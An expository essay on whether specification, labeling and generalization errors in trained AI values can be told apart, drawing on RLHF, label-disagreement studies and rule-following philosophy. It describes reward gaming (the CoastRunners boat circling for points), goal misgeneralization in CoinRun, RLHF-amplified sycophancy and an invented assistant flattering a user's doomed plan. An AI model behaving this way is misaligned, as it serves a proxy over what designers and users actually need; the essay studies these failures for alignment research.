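# Whether specification, labeling and generalization errors in AI values can be separated

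## What specification, labeling and generalization errors are

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. When a trained system favors something its designers did not want, researchers usually look for one of three errors. In a specification error, the designers asked for the wrong thing. In a labeling error, the people who judged the system's practice answers judged them wrongly. In a generalization error, the request and the judgments were both sound, but the system still drew the wrong lesson for situations outside its training. The names suggest separate defects with separate repairs, but there is also an argument that they are three descriptions of one defect, in which case the question of which error caused a given failure has no answer.

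In this literature, a system's "values" are the preferences that show in its behavior, whatever goes on inside it, so the word means less than it does in ethics. A failure of values differs from a failure of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for game-playing programs. A program that does nothing sensible in a new setting has failed in capability, while one that still dodges every obstacle but navigates to the wrong place has kept its capabilities and pursued the wrong goal. The argument about specification, labeling and generalization errors concerns only wrong goals.

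### How a language model comes to have values

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The resulting base model has broad information but no settled way of dealing with a user. It learns one in post-training, and the most important part of post-training for values is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

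In rough outline, developers write down what they want in a document of principles or in guidelines for labelers, the people who judge the model's answers. Labelers read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and each such judgment is a label. (A label can also be a rating or a reward, and some developers have another AI model do part of the judging.) Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a number, and it is trained until the reply that labelers preferred usually gets the higher number. The language model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. After release, users enter prompts that no labeler has read.

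Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that don't come from labelers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists reward functions that programmers write by hand, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers can reward answers in mathematics and code that are verifiably correct. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a reply was kind or fair, so training values relies heavily on labels.

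A principle therefore affects the replies users see only indirectly. Labelers apply it to particular replies, the reward model learns from their choices how to score replies, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. It then answers prompts that were not in the training set. Both models learn from examples, and either can generalize badly.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

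In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" for the task of conveying to a learning system precisely what its designers want from it. The word also refers to what the designers managed to express in rules, instructions, a reward function or a loss function (a formula that measures how badly the system is doing).

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using a household robot as the example. The ideal specification is the hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which here is for the robot to move a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer actually builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed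 specification is what the robot does in the real world, which Rudner and Toner note typically differs from both of the others.

In these terms, a specification error is a gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designers wanted, and the design specification, which is what they expressed. Labeling and generalization errors both fall between the design specification and the system's behavior. The scheme is less helpful for telling these two apart because it has no level for labels. A hand-written reward formula doesn't need one, since it computes the rewards itself. When people assign the rewards, the system learns from their many small judgments rather than directly from the written principle. These judgments could count as part of the design specification or as attempts to apply it, and the definitions below treat them as the latter.

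A labeling error is a label that differs from the one the specification, correctly applied, would give. A generalization error is wrong behavior in a new situation by a system whose training examples were labeled correctly. We can call a label mistaken only if the specification has a correct application to the case, and we can call a generalization mistaken only if the labels were right. Much of the dispute is about how often these conditions hold.

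### A clean case of each

The standard example of a specification error is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. There were no labelers to make mistakes, and the program went wrong without being put in an unfamiliar setting. DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of behavior to a misspecified task,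 not a flaw in the learning algorithm.

In a labeling error, the principle is clear and the labeler understands it, but the recorded label is wrong. For example, a labeler might correctly decide that the left of two replies is better, then click on the one on the right. *STRAPPER* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences, simulates accidental errors by flipping each preference with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.05, one label in twenty, on average, records the opposite of what the labeler meant. That rate is realistic, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistake rates between 5 and 10 percent in its experiments with human labelers. Noise at that level had a minor impact in most of the games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

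Labels can go wrong in more complicated ways than simple slips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preference ambiguity as a separate problem, where more than one reply is valid because users want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that labelers' inconsistency was systematic in two datasets. The mis-click is a useful example because it involves neither ambiguous preferences nor systematic inconsistency.

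Another video game, CoinRun, provides a clean example of a generalization error. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. They always put the coin at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall, but moved it to a random reachable place in the test levels. There, the trained agent ran and jumped as capably as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

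The reward function and every reward it produced were correct in every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which a system pursues an undesired goal even though its specification is correct.

An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, which makes it easy to misjudge how badly it failed to learn the intended goal. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. In test levels with the coin displaced, the agent got it 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for the baseline agent. The study suggests that this small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

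When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably at test. They changed only the levels and kept the same reward function. So one can describe the original failure as a bad inference by the agent or as a gap in its training data, and the choice between those descriptions is a central part of the argument.

### Two categories or three

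Many accounts use only two categories. In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues still describe two ways for misalignment to arise: "goal misspecification", in which the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation", in which the system draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Their example of misgeneralisation is CoinRun. For misspecification, they cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. By the definitions above, an evaluator who was supposed to reward correct answers but approved a wrong one made a labeling error. The report has no separate category for labeling errors, so it counts this case as misspecification.

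*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also distinguishes misspecification from misgeneralization. It equates the first with "outer" misalignment and relates the second to "inner" misalignment, though the usefulness of those terms is disputed. Both faults can occur in one system, and either is enough to misalign it. *Outer vs inner misalignment* tests for the difference by checking how the competent but unwanted behavior scores on the original reward. A high score indicates misspecification and a low score indicates misgeneralization, which classifies the boat and coin examples correctly. The test works there because anyone can look up the reward function in both games, but it is harder to apply to language models trained on human judgment.

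### The supportive assistant

In an invented example, a company trains an assistant under the principle "be supportive and honest". Labelers who have been given this principle compare thousands of replies. After release, a user writes that he is about to leave his job and borrow against his house to sell ice cubes by ordinary post. The plan can't work because the ice will melt on the way, but the assistant calls it bold and original and wishes him luck.

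Three engineers look into it. The first says the principle is at fault because it asks for support and honesty but doesn't cover cases where they conflict. The second says the labels are at fault because the principle plainly ruled out false praise, but labelers still rated warm replies above frank ones. The third says the principle and the labels were both fine, but the labelers had seen mostly poems and school essays, where encouragement was the right response, and the assistant responded the same way when a man's mortgage was involved.

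Each diagnosis fits the transcript, and the situation is realistic. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, which gave helpful answers to harmful requests. The paper's possible explanations include instructions telling labelers to put helpfulness first, noise in the labels, and a shortage of harmful prompts in training, which correspond closely to the three engineers' diagnoses.

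### The argument to be tested

The case for treating the errors as one goes like this:

1. A label is an interpretation of the specification.
2. Generalization depends entirely on the data.
3. So any value failure is a specification error, a labeling error and a generalization error at once.

The principle "Be supportive and honest" does not settle what the assistant should tell the man with the ice cubes or the author of a weak poem. Labelers settled such questions one at a time, and their answers gave the principle whatever meaning it had in training. If they favored praise, then the principle, as they interpreted it, meant favoring praise, and it makes little difference whether one blames the principle's wording or the labelers' reading of it. The assistant's answer about the ice cubes then followed from the examples it had learned from. On this view, the three engineers are describing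 the same fault.

This argument is persuasive when the principle is vague, but it fits clear-cut errors less well. A labeler who presses the wrong key by accident doesn't seem to be interpreting anything, and the CoastRunners boat had no labelers to interpret its score. A defender might answer that the score was a kind of automatic label, or that CoinRun's designers underspecified what they wanted by never moving the coin. Both replies broaden the usual meanings of "label" and "underspecified", and if those meanings become broad enough, the argument is true by definition.

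The errors could be separable in three senses. They are separable by definition if each can be defined so that it could occur without the others. They are separable by cause if it is possible to determine how much each error contributed to an actual failure. They are separable by evidence if someone with access to the system and its records could tell which error had occurred.

Suppose a recipe misprints "teaspoon" of salt as "tablespoon", and the cook's hand also slips. The two errors are separable by definition, because they are different things and either could happen alone. They are not separable by cause if the soup would have survived either one and only the combination made it inedible, because the damage then can't be divided between them. Whether they are separable by evidence depends on what can be observed. A guest who only tastes the soup cannot tell what happened, but one who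 can check the author's manuscript and has watched the cook perhaps can.

A writer can therefore deny one kind of separability and accept another without contradiction. The claim that nobody could tell from the ice-cube transcript which error produced it is about evidence, and is probably true. Even so, the company's labelers, its written principle and the assistant's extrapolation may still be able to go wrong independently. The claim that every failure is all three errors at once is most naturally read as one about definition, and the difficulty of diagnosis is not enough to support it.

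## Whether a label is an interpretation of the specification

The labelers in the ice-cube example had one principle, "be supportive and honest", and thousands of pairs of replies to compare. Suppose one pair responds to someone who asked for an opinion on a weak poem. One reply only praises the poem's single good line, and the other also says that the rest is hard to follow. Neither is dishonest or unkind, but the labeler has to mark one as better, and the principle doesn't determine which. According to premise 1, every label, like this one, records the labeler's decision about what the principle means for the case.

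### Why a rule does not settle its own application

Philosophers call a general version of this premise the problem of rule-following. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the even numbers. He does so correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing he is carrying on as before. Every example he has seen fits what he is doing, and he could also take any further explanation in an unexpected way. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), invents an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit both operations. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer for them to give to 68 + 57.

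A labeler with a written principle and a few worked examples is in much the same position as the pupil. Lawyers have come to a similar view through practice. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the written principles that developers use in AI training with statutes and quotes a maxim from legal scholarship: "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation".

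Wittgenstein held that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in how people act on it. He argued that an interpretation is another form of words, so if every application of a rule required one, the interpretation would itself need interpreting, and nobody could ever apply the rule. For Kripke, someone counts as adding if their answers agree with those of others in their community who add. On both accounts, a person who answers 5 has made a mistake.

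The rule-following problem therefore gives premise 1 less support than it first seems to. A rule's words alone cannot determine what it requires, but the rule can still have right and wrong applications. If Kripke's community account is even roughly right, a principle has a correct application wherever competent labelers apply it in the same way, and researchers can measure how often they agree.

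### Labels with a rule and labels without one

Whether a label interprets a specification also depends on whether the labelers received one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the creators of a dataset write one belief into the guidelines, and labelers apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, the creators ask labelers for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues advise creators to aim explicitly for one or the other.

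Under descriptive annotation, there is no written guideline for an annotator to misapply. The developers have expressed what they want only through the labels, so the labels are the specification. An annotator can still misreport a preference. The company with the supportive assistant meant its labeling to be prescriptive, but its instructions were only four words long, so a labeler choosing between two honest replies to a poet has to rely mostly on personal taste.

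Even with a more definite rule, labeling isn't deduction. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three observable features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers judge every item in each of two conditions. In one condition, workers who had not seen the code answered whether each feature was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if any was. In the other, workers read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it.

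The two procedures should give the same result, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of the features. But the answers of workers who only reported facts implied more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap persisted when the researchers told the fact-reporting workers what the judgment was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

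This partly supports premise 1, because the workers who judged violations apparently took account of a consideration that is not in the code. However, a company that collects reports of fact and uses them to enforce a rule will get harsher labels than it wanted, even though no worker has made a mistake and the rule's wording is fine. The fault is in the question the company asked its workers, which is best counted as part of the specification because it is one of the ways designers express what they want. Models trained on the factual labels lost about as much accuracy as they would have lost from 20 to 40 percent added label noise.

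The two groups also differed significantly on only a minority of individual items, ranging from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals. A test with 20 workers on each side will miss small differences, but on many items the features were plainly present or absent, and the workers had little to interpret.

### Where labelers' disagreements come from

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences among plausible labels. These differences arise when an item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank distinguishes them from errors, such as slips of attention. If every label were an interpretation of the specification, researchers who sorted disagreements by cause would find no such slips.

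In *Different Tastes of Entities*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which annotators mark the names in a text as persons, organizations, places or miscellaneous. They took cases where two sets of labels for the same text disagreed and had a computational linguist trace each disagreement to a difference between guidelines, an ambiguity in the text, or an annotator's error.

| Source of disagreement | English (200 cases) | Danish (118 cases) | Bavarian (64 cases) |
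|---|---|---|---|
| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Annotator error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |

The results differ between the languages because the English cases come from a well-known dataset that successive teams had already corrected, so most of the remaining differences were changes of policy. The Bavarian labels came from two annotators working independently, and nobody had yet reconciled their work. Peng and colleagues call this the more common situation. Error accounted for two out of three of the Bavarian disagreements.

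A defender of premise 1 could point to Edeka, a German supermarket chain. When a Bavarian text mentions Edeka as somewhere to go, annotators may mark it as a place or as an organization. The study counts that disagreement as an annotator's error because the Bavarian guidelines settle the matter, but notes that in the English data it would count as a difference between guidelines. So a label is only ever wrong relative to some guideline, which is already part of the definition of a labeling error. The Bavarian disagreement fits that definition, because the annotators shared one guideline that covered the case and one of them departed from it.

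Sorting the disagreements also requires judgment. Two assessors who classified the same 50 English disagreements reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had the most trouble deciding whether an annotator had lacked knowledge or the text had lacked context.

Preferences between AI replies are closer than names to the judgments that shape an assistant's values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of such preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair of replies as contested if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and listed the likely causes, often several for one pair.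 Length was the most common, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, and about a fifth of the contested pairs in each dataset involved an ambiguous prompt. They conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes rather than their errors.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, restate this result numerically, saying that fewer than 25 percent of the contested cases are pure annotation error. The original study doesn't really support that figure. Its only "errors" category, which covers 14 percent of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, refers to mistakes in the AI replies, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. The study has no category for a labeler who pressed the wrong key, and someone reading the pair afterwards could hardly recognize such a slip. If one reply were much longer,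 the slip would look like a disagreement about length. Slips could also be common. If each of four annotators independently recorded the wrong preference once in twenty labels, about 19 percent of the pairs on which they really agreed would still show a split.

The better-supported finding is that people asked what they prefer often want different things. But standard reward models predicted almost as strong a preference when annotators disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. When labelers interpret an open-ended principle in conflicting ways, training tends to produce a model that follows one interpretation, even though nobody chose it. In that sense, the labels determine what the principle means in practice.

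### How much a longer rule settles

When AI models do the labeling, researchers can cheaply give the same rule and the same case to many judges. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five AI models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the cases, and for two of those, in more than 85 percent. One of the two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a reply about a spreadsheet. The original rules were written for choosing the better of two replies, and He and colleagues reworded them as requirements on a single reply, which may have made some of them harder to apply. Having all the judges use the same strategy from legal interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly,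 generally reduced the disagreement, though how much depended on the rule.

A specification with many principles can also leave the labeler to decide between them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. As in the ice cube example, the assistant has to weigh obliging the user against telling the truth about a business plan. The researchers had three AI judges use OpenAI's published model specification to rate replies from OpenAI's own models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and agreement among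 all three was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. Much of their disagreement came from different readings of the principles.

The same study looked for scenarios in which no reply seemed able to satisfy the specification. Five OpenAI models all failed the specification in 9.7 percent of the scenarios where their replies differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they differed least. The researchers take this as a sign of contradictions in the specification. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since models from one company could also share a training flaw. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict, so the rates don't carry over to everyday use. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and a third belonged to Anthropic's fellowship program.

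The same judge can apply the same rule differently depending on whether it also sees other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification, sometimes one at a time and sometimes all together. In one conversation, a user asks whether a ten-year-old can safely take melatonin, and the assistant suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the whole set. For 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, seeing the whole set changed the judgments significantly, nearly always toward leniency.

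When a label changes with the number of other rules on the page, a poor specification is hard to distinguish from poor labeling. Such a label is not much like a decision about what the rule means, but it isn't clearly a mistake either, because lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it. Liao and colleagues could reduce the inconsistency either by retraining a judge or by rewriting the rules, and they find it difficult to attribute the problem to the judge or the rules alone.

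However, more detailed rules can remove a great deal of disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco AI Defense, which sells protection for AI systems, replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents full of decision criteria, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines. They then compared how often pairs of AI models disagreed when labeling real conversations.

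The abstract reports that disagreement fell by up to 57 times, which is the best result in a wide range. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations before they were given the long document, and in 0.4 with it. Disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 about whether a conversation contained hate speech fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000. Across the three strongest models, 191 disagreements remained. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these by hand and judged most of them ambiguous. Typically, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by already having a view of how suspicious to be of the user. Outsiders can't check that judgment because the company has not released the documents. Models trained in similar ways may also agree for reasons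 unrelated to the text.

The longer rule would not have reduced disagreement so much if labels were free interpretations regardless of the rule. In the same study, three people working from the long document disagreed about the non-violent crime label in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three AI models disagreed in 84. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which the human majority and the AI majority differed. They found people filing a conversation under a neighboring category without checking whether the one in front of them also applied, or reacting to a death threat without applying the document's criteria. The document had settled these cases, but the labelers didn't follow it. Berlin and Swanda argue that this happened because nobody can hold so many rules in mind at once. If so, adding detail to a specification reduces how much people have to interpret but gives them more chances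 to misread it.

### Labels that the labeler would take back

The main objection to premise 1 is that some labels, such as the mis-click, don't express any reading of the rule. If the labeler were shown the record, she would correct it without changing her mind about anything. If interpreting a rule means taking a view of what it requires, a mis-click is not an interpretation, because it doesn't reflect anyone's view.

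A defender could reply that the reward model learns from the recorded label and not from what she meant, so her slip changes the working meaning of the principle as much as a considered judgment would. The reply is right about the effect, but it reduces Premise 1 to the claim that labels influence training, which nobody disputes. The premise has to mean more than that, because a mistake can have an effect without being an interpretation. A court clerk who types the wrong number of months into a sentence may keep someone in prison longer, but the clerk has not interpreted the law.

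The objection is only useful in practice if someone can find the slips. Without further assumptions, it is provably impossible to tell from choices alone which of them reflect a person's values and which are mistakes. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected more than choices. Their dataset, VariErr, uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a statement and decide whether it makes a second statement true, makes it false, or does neither. The researchers deliberately took 500 items from a collection over which earlier annotators had disagreed.

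In the first round, four annotators labeled every item, giving it more than one label if they saw fit, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. After at least a month, the same four people received all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. An explanation counted as self-validated if its writer now approved it. A label counted as an error if none of its explanations was self-validated. Otherwise the label was kept, even if another label on the same item was kept too.

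For one item, four annotators judged whether a statement made a claim true, made it false or left it open. The statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the claim was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the claim was left open, because the statement mentions only how low the price can go, and all four later approved their explanations. A third marked the claim as true, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four rejected in the second round, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth marked the claim as false because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, then rejected that explanation a month or more later, although two colleagues accepted it. VariErr records both withdrawn labels as errors.

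Overall, the annotators approved 89 percent of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels that the items had received, 129 (about 15 percent) counted as errors because no annotator still endorsed their own explanation for the label. Removing these errors raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The disagreements therefore included both mistakes that annotators recognized as their own and differences that they stood by.

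It is imperfect, as the preprint item suggests. Annotators saw their colleagues' arguments before judging their own, so some withdrawals may be changes of mind rather than discovered mistakes. An annotator who misunderstands the task in the same way twice will also approve the same wrong label twice. Other annotators are more likely to notice the error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a version in which a majority of the other three annotators must approve an explanation. This version removed more labels and raised agreement to 0.69, but a majority can also outvote a legitimate minority reading.

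The researchers then tested whether the errors could be found without consulting the annotators who had made them. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious in several ways and counted the true errors among the top 100. Random ranking would find about 15. Methods that track how a small model learns each label found between 18 and 24. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46, and ranking labels by how many colleagues approved them found 47. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do better. But more than half of the 100 labels that the three trained colleagues trusted least were not errors, even though the colleagues had read every explanation. The annotators' own second look therefore supplied information that other people could not easily reconstruct.

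Collecting that information takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 items, and a preference dataset can contain 10,000 pairs or more. A company could still put a random sample of its labels through both rounds to estimate how common retracted labels are. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the procedure to work for other tasks but haven't tried it on them. It could be harder to use for value judgments, because a labeler who prefers a different reply a month later may just be in a different mood.

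### A slip, a misreading and a defensible reading

Three labels from the supportive assistant's training data show how much of premise 1 still holds. In each case, the labeler marked the warmer of two replies as better.

A labeler comparing two replies about a school essay decided that the frank one was better but pressed the key for the warm one by mistake. She would retract the label as soon as she saw it. Her label is a slip rather than an interpretation of the specification, so premise 1 is false of it.

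Another essay dates the Battle of Hastings to 1166, a century late, and the warm reply assures the student that all the facts are right. The labeler chose that reply because he thought "honest" applied only to what the assistant says about itself. He has interpreted the principle and would probably defend his label a month later, so premise 1 is true of him. But his interpretation is wrong, so he has also made a labeling error. The principle rules out telling a student something false about an essay, and his colleagues could explain this to him without inventing new policy. How much of the blame is his depends on how many labelers read the principle his way. If one in fifty does, he needs correcting, and if twenty do, the company should rewrite the principle.

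The last label is on the weak poem, where both replies were truthful and the labeler preferred the one that stopped after the praise. She thinks honesty forbids false praise but doesn't require anyone to volunteer every criticism. A colleague thinks a poet who asks for an opinion deserves to hear all of it. Both readings are defensible, and the four-word specification doesn't settle which is right. Premise 1 describes this label exactly, and the studies of preferences and of AI constitutions suggest that such labels are common wherever a short principle is applied to a question of value.

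Yet the poem supports the larger argument less than one would expect. If the specification leaves the choice between the two replies open, neither label departs from it, and if the company dislikes the result, the fault is in what it asked for. When the label is a defensible interpretation, the only error is a gap in the specification.

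## Whether labelers' mistakes can be told apart from their values

A labeler who presses the wrong key, one who misreads the principle and one who likes praise all leave the same record, which shows only that the flattering reply won. Often the company has no other evidence. Suppose it gives 100 anonymous labelers one comparison each between a flattering reply and an honest one, and the flattering reply wins 30 times.

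If 30 of 100 labels favor flattery over honesty, there could be at least three explanations. The labelers might all value honesty and err 30 percent of the time. Or 30 percent of them might value flattery and the rest honesty, with nobody making mistakes. Or they might all value flattery and err 70 percent of the time. If the company wants to learn its labelers' own preferences, as in descriptive annotation, then 30 labels are wrong in the first case, none in the second, and 70 in the third.

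Let v be the share of labelers who value flattery, and e the rate at which labelers pick the reply they value less. The expected share of flattering choices is

v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e.

The counts show only that this is about 0.3, and one equation can't determine two unknowns. Setting v to 0.1 and e to 0.25 fits the counts equally well. A million comparisons would give the company a more precise estimate of the 0.3 but still wouldn't determine v or e.

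*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves more generally that anonymous choices between two replies reveal which way labelers lean on average, but not how much of their disagreement is stable. The proof also allows for labelers who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it, which could describe up to 60 of the 100 labelers here. If those 60 chose at random, about 30 of them would pick flattery, and the other 40 labelers would all prefer honesty. Depending on the cause of the disagreement, a company might want to clean up noisy labels, serve people with different tastes differently, or ask a clearer question. The paper shows that no test on anonymous choices alone can reliably determine which of these the company should do.

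### Planner and reward

Observing more varied behavior than key presses doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behavior and tries to infer both. They assume, in the observer's favor, that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching can't help.

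Their first theorem is that, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behavior. A labeler who picks the honest reply every time could therefore value flattery but have a planner that never acts on that value. The theorem holds because it allows any planner, and any rule that excluded planners like this one would be an assumption about how people err.

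If an AI system has only observed the person it tries to serve, any policy it chooses will be at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function that it can't rule out.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't help enough, even though a planner that ignores what the person wants seems contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

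Some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are very simple. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner just produces their behavior. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the most rewarding action. In a third, the person hates everything they do, and the planner picks the least rewarding action. A program for any of these needs only a program for the behavior and a few extra lines. No correct pair can have a much shorter program, because running its planner on its reward function already gives the behavior. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which converting between the behavior and these pairs takes little code, because someone could design a language that represents the true pair with a single character.

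Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the true pair also leaves the behavior unchanged. The reward function changes sign, and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, so the two reversals cancel. For example, labelers who value honesty and err 30 percent of the time behave the same as labelers who value flattery and err 70 percent of the time. The program for the reversed pair is hardly any longer than the program for the true one.

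The last step in the argument is that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a search for the simplest pair would miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but state it only as a conjecture. They point out that a true account of a person has to include the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The absurd pairs leave all this out. However, a person's wants and biases might generate their behavior, in which case the shortest program for the behavior could already contain them. The paper doesn't rule this out. The true pair would then be shorter than the absurd ones, but only by a few lines of code, and its mirror image would be almost as short.

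Someone who infers values from behavior wants another system to maximize the inferred reward function on its own, without the planning model it was paired with. If the function's sign is reversed, that system will work against the person's values. Any scientific theory can also be rewritten with two canceling minus signs, but physicists don't worry about this because both versions predict the same events.

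### Asking the same labeler again

If the company can identify its labelers, it can give them the same comparison twice. The table shows what it would find if errors were independent. The last row adds the possibility that everyone values honesty but some labelers have a fixed bias toward flattery.

| Explanation | Flattering choices | Same labeler gives two different answers | Two labelers give different answers |
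|---|---|---|---|
| All value honesty and err 30% of the time | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| 30% value flattery and nobody errs | 30% | 0% | 42% |
| All value flattery and err 70% of the time | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| All value honesty, but 30% have a fixed bias | 30% | 0% | 42% |

Asking labelers the same question more than once helps distinguish stable disagreement from inconsistency. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the last two columns measures stable disagreement exactly, and that letting labelers abstain shows how many have no preference. But labelers who often contradict themselves could all value honesty or all value flattery. Even if no one contradicts themselves, the 30 percent could have different values or a fixed bias.

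A bias can affect most of a labeler's choices, so labelers could err 70 percent of the time, even though slips of the finger are unlikely to cause that many errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes one possible bias, in which labelers reward answers for agreeing with the view in the prompt. Their choices would look the same if they valued agreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person will pass any consistency test while measuring the wrong thing. Inconsistency doesn't prove a mistake either, since someone who prefers one reply in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. How a company treats inconsistent annotators matters, because when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of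 prompts.

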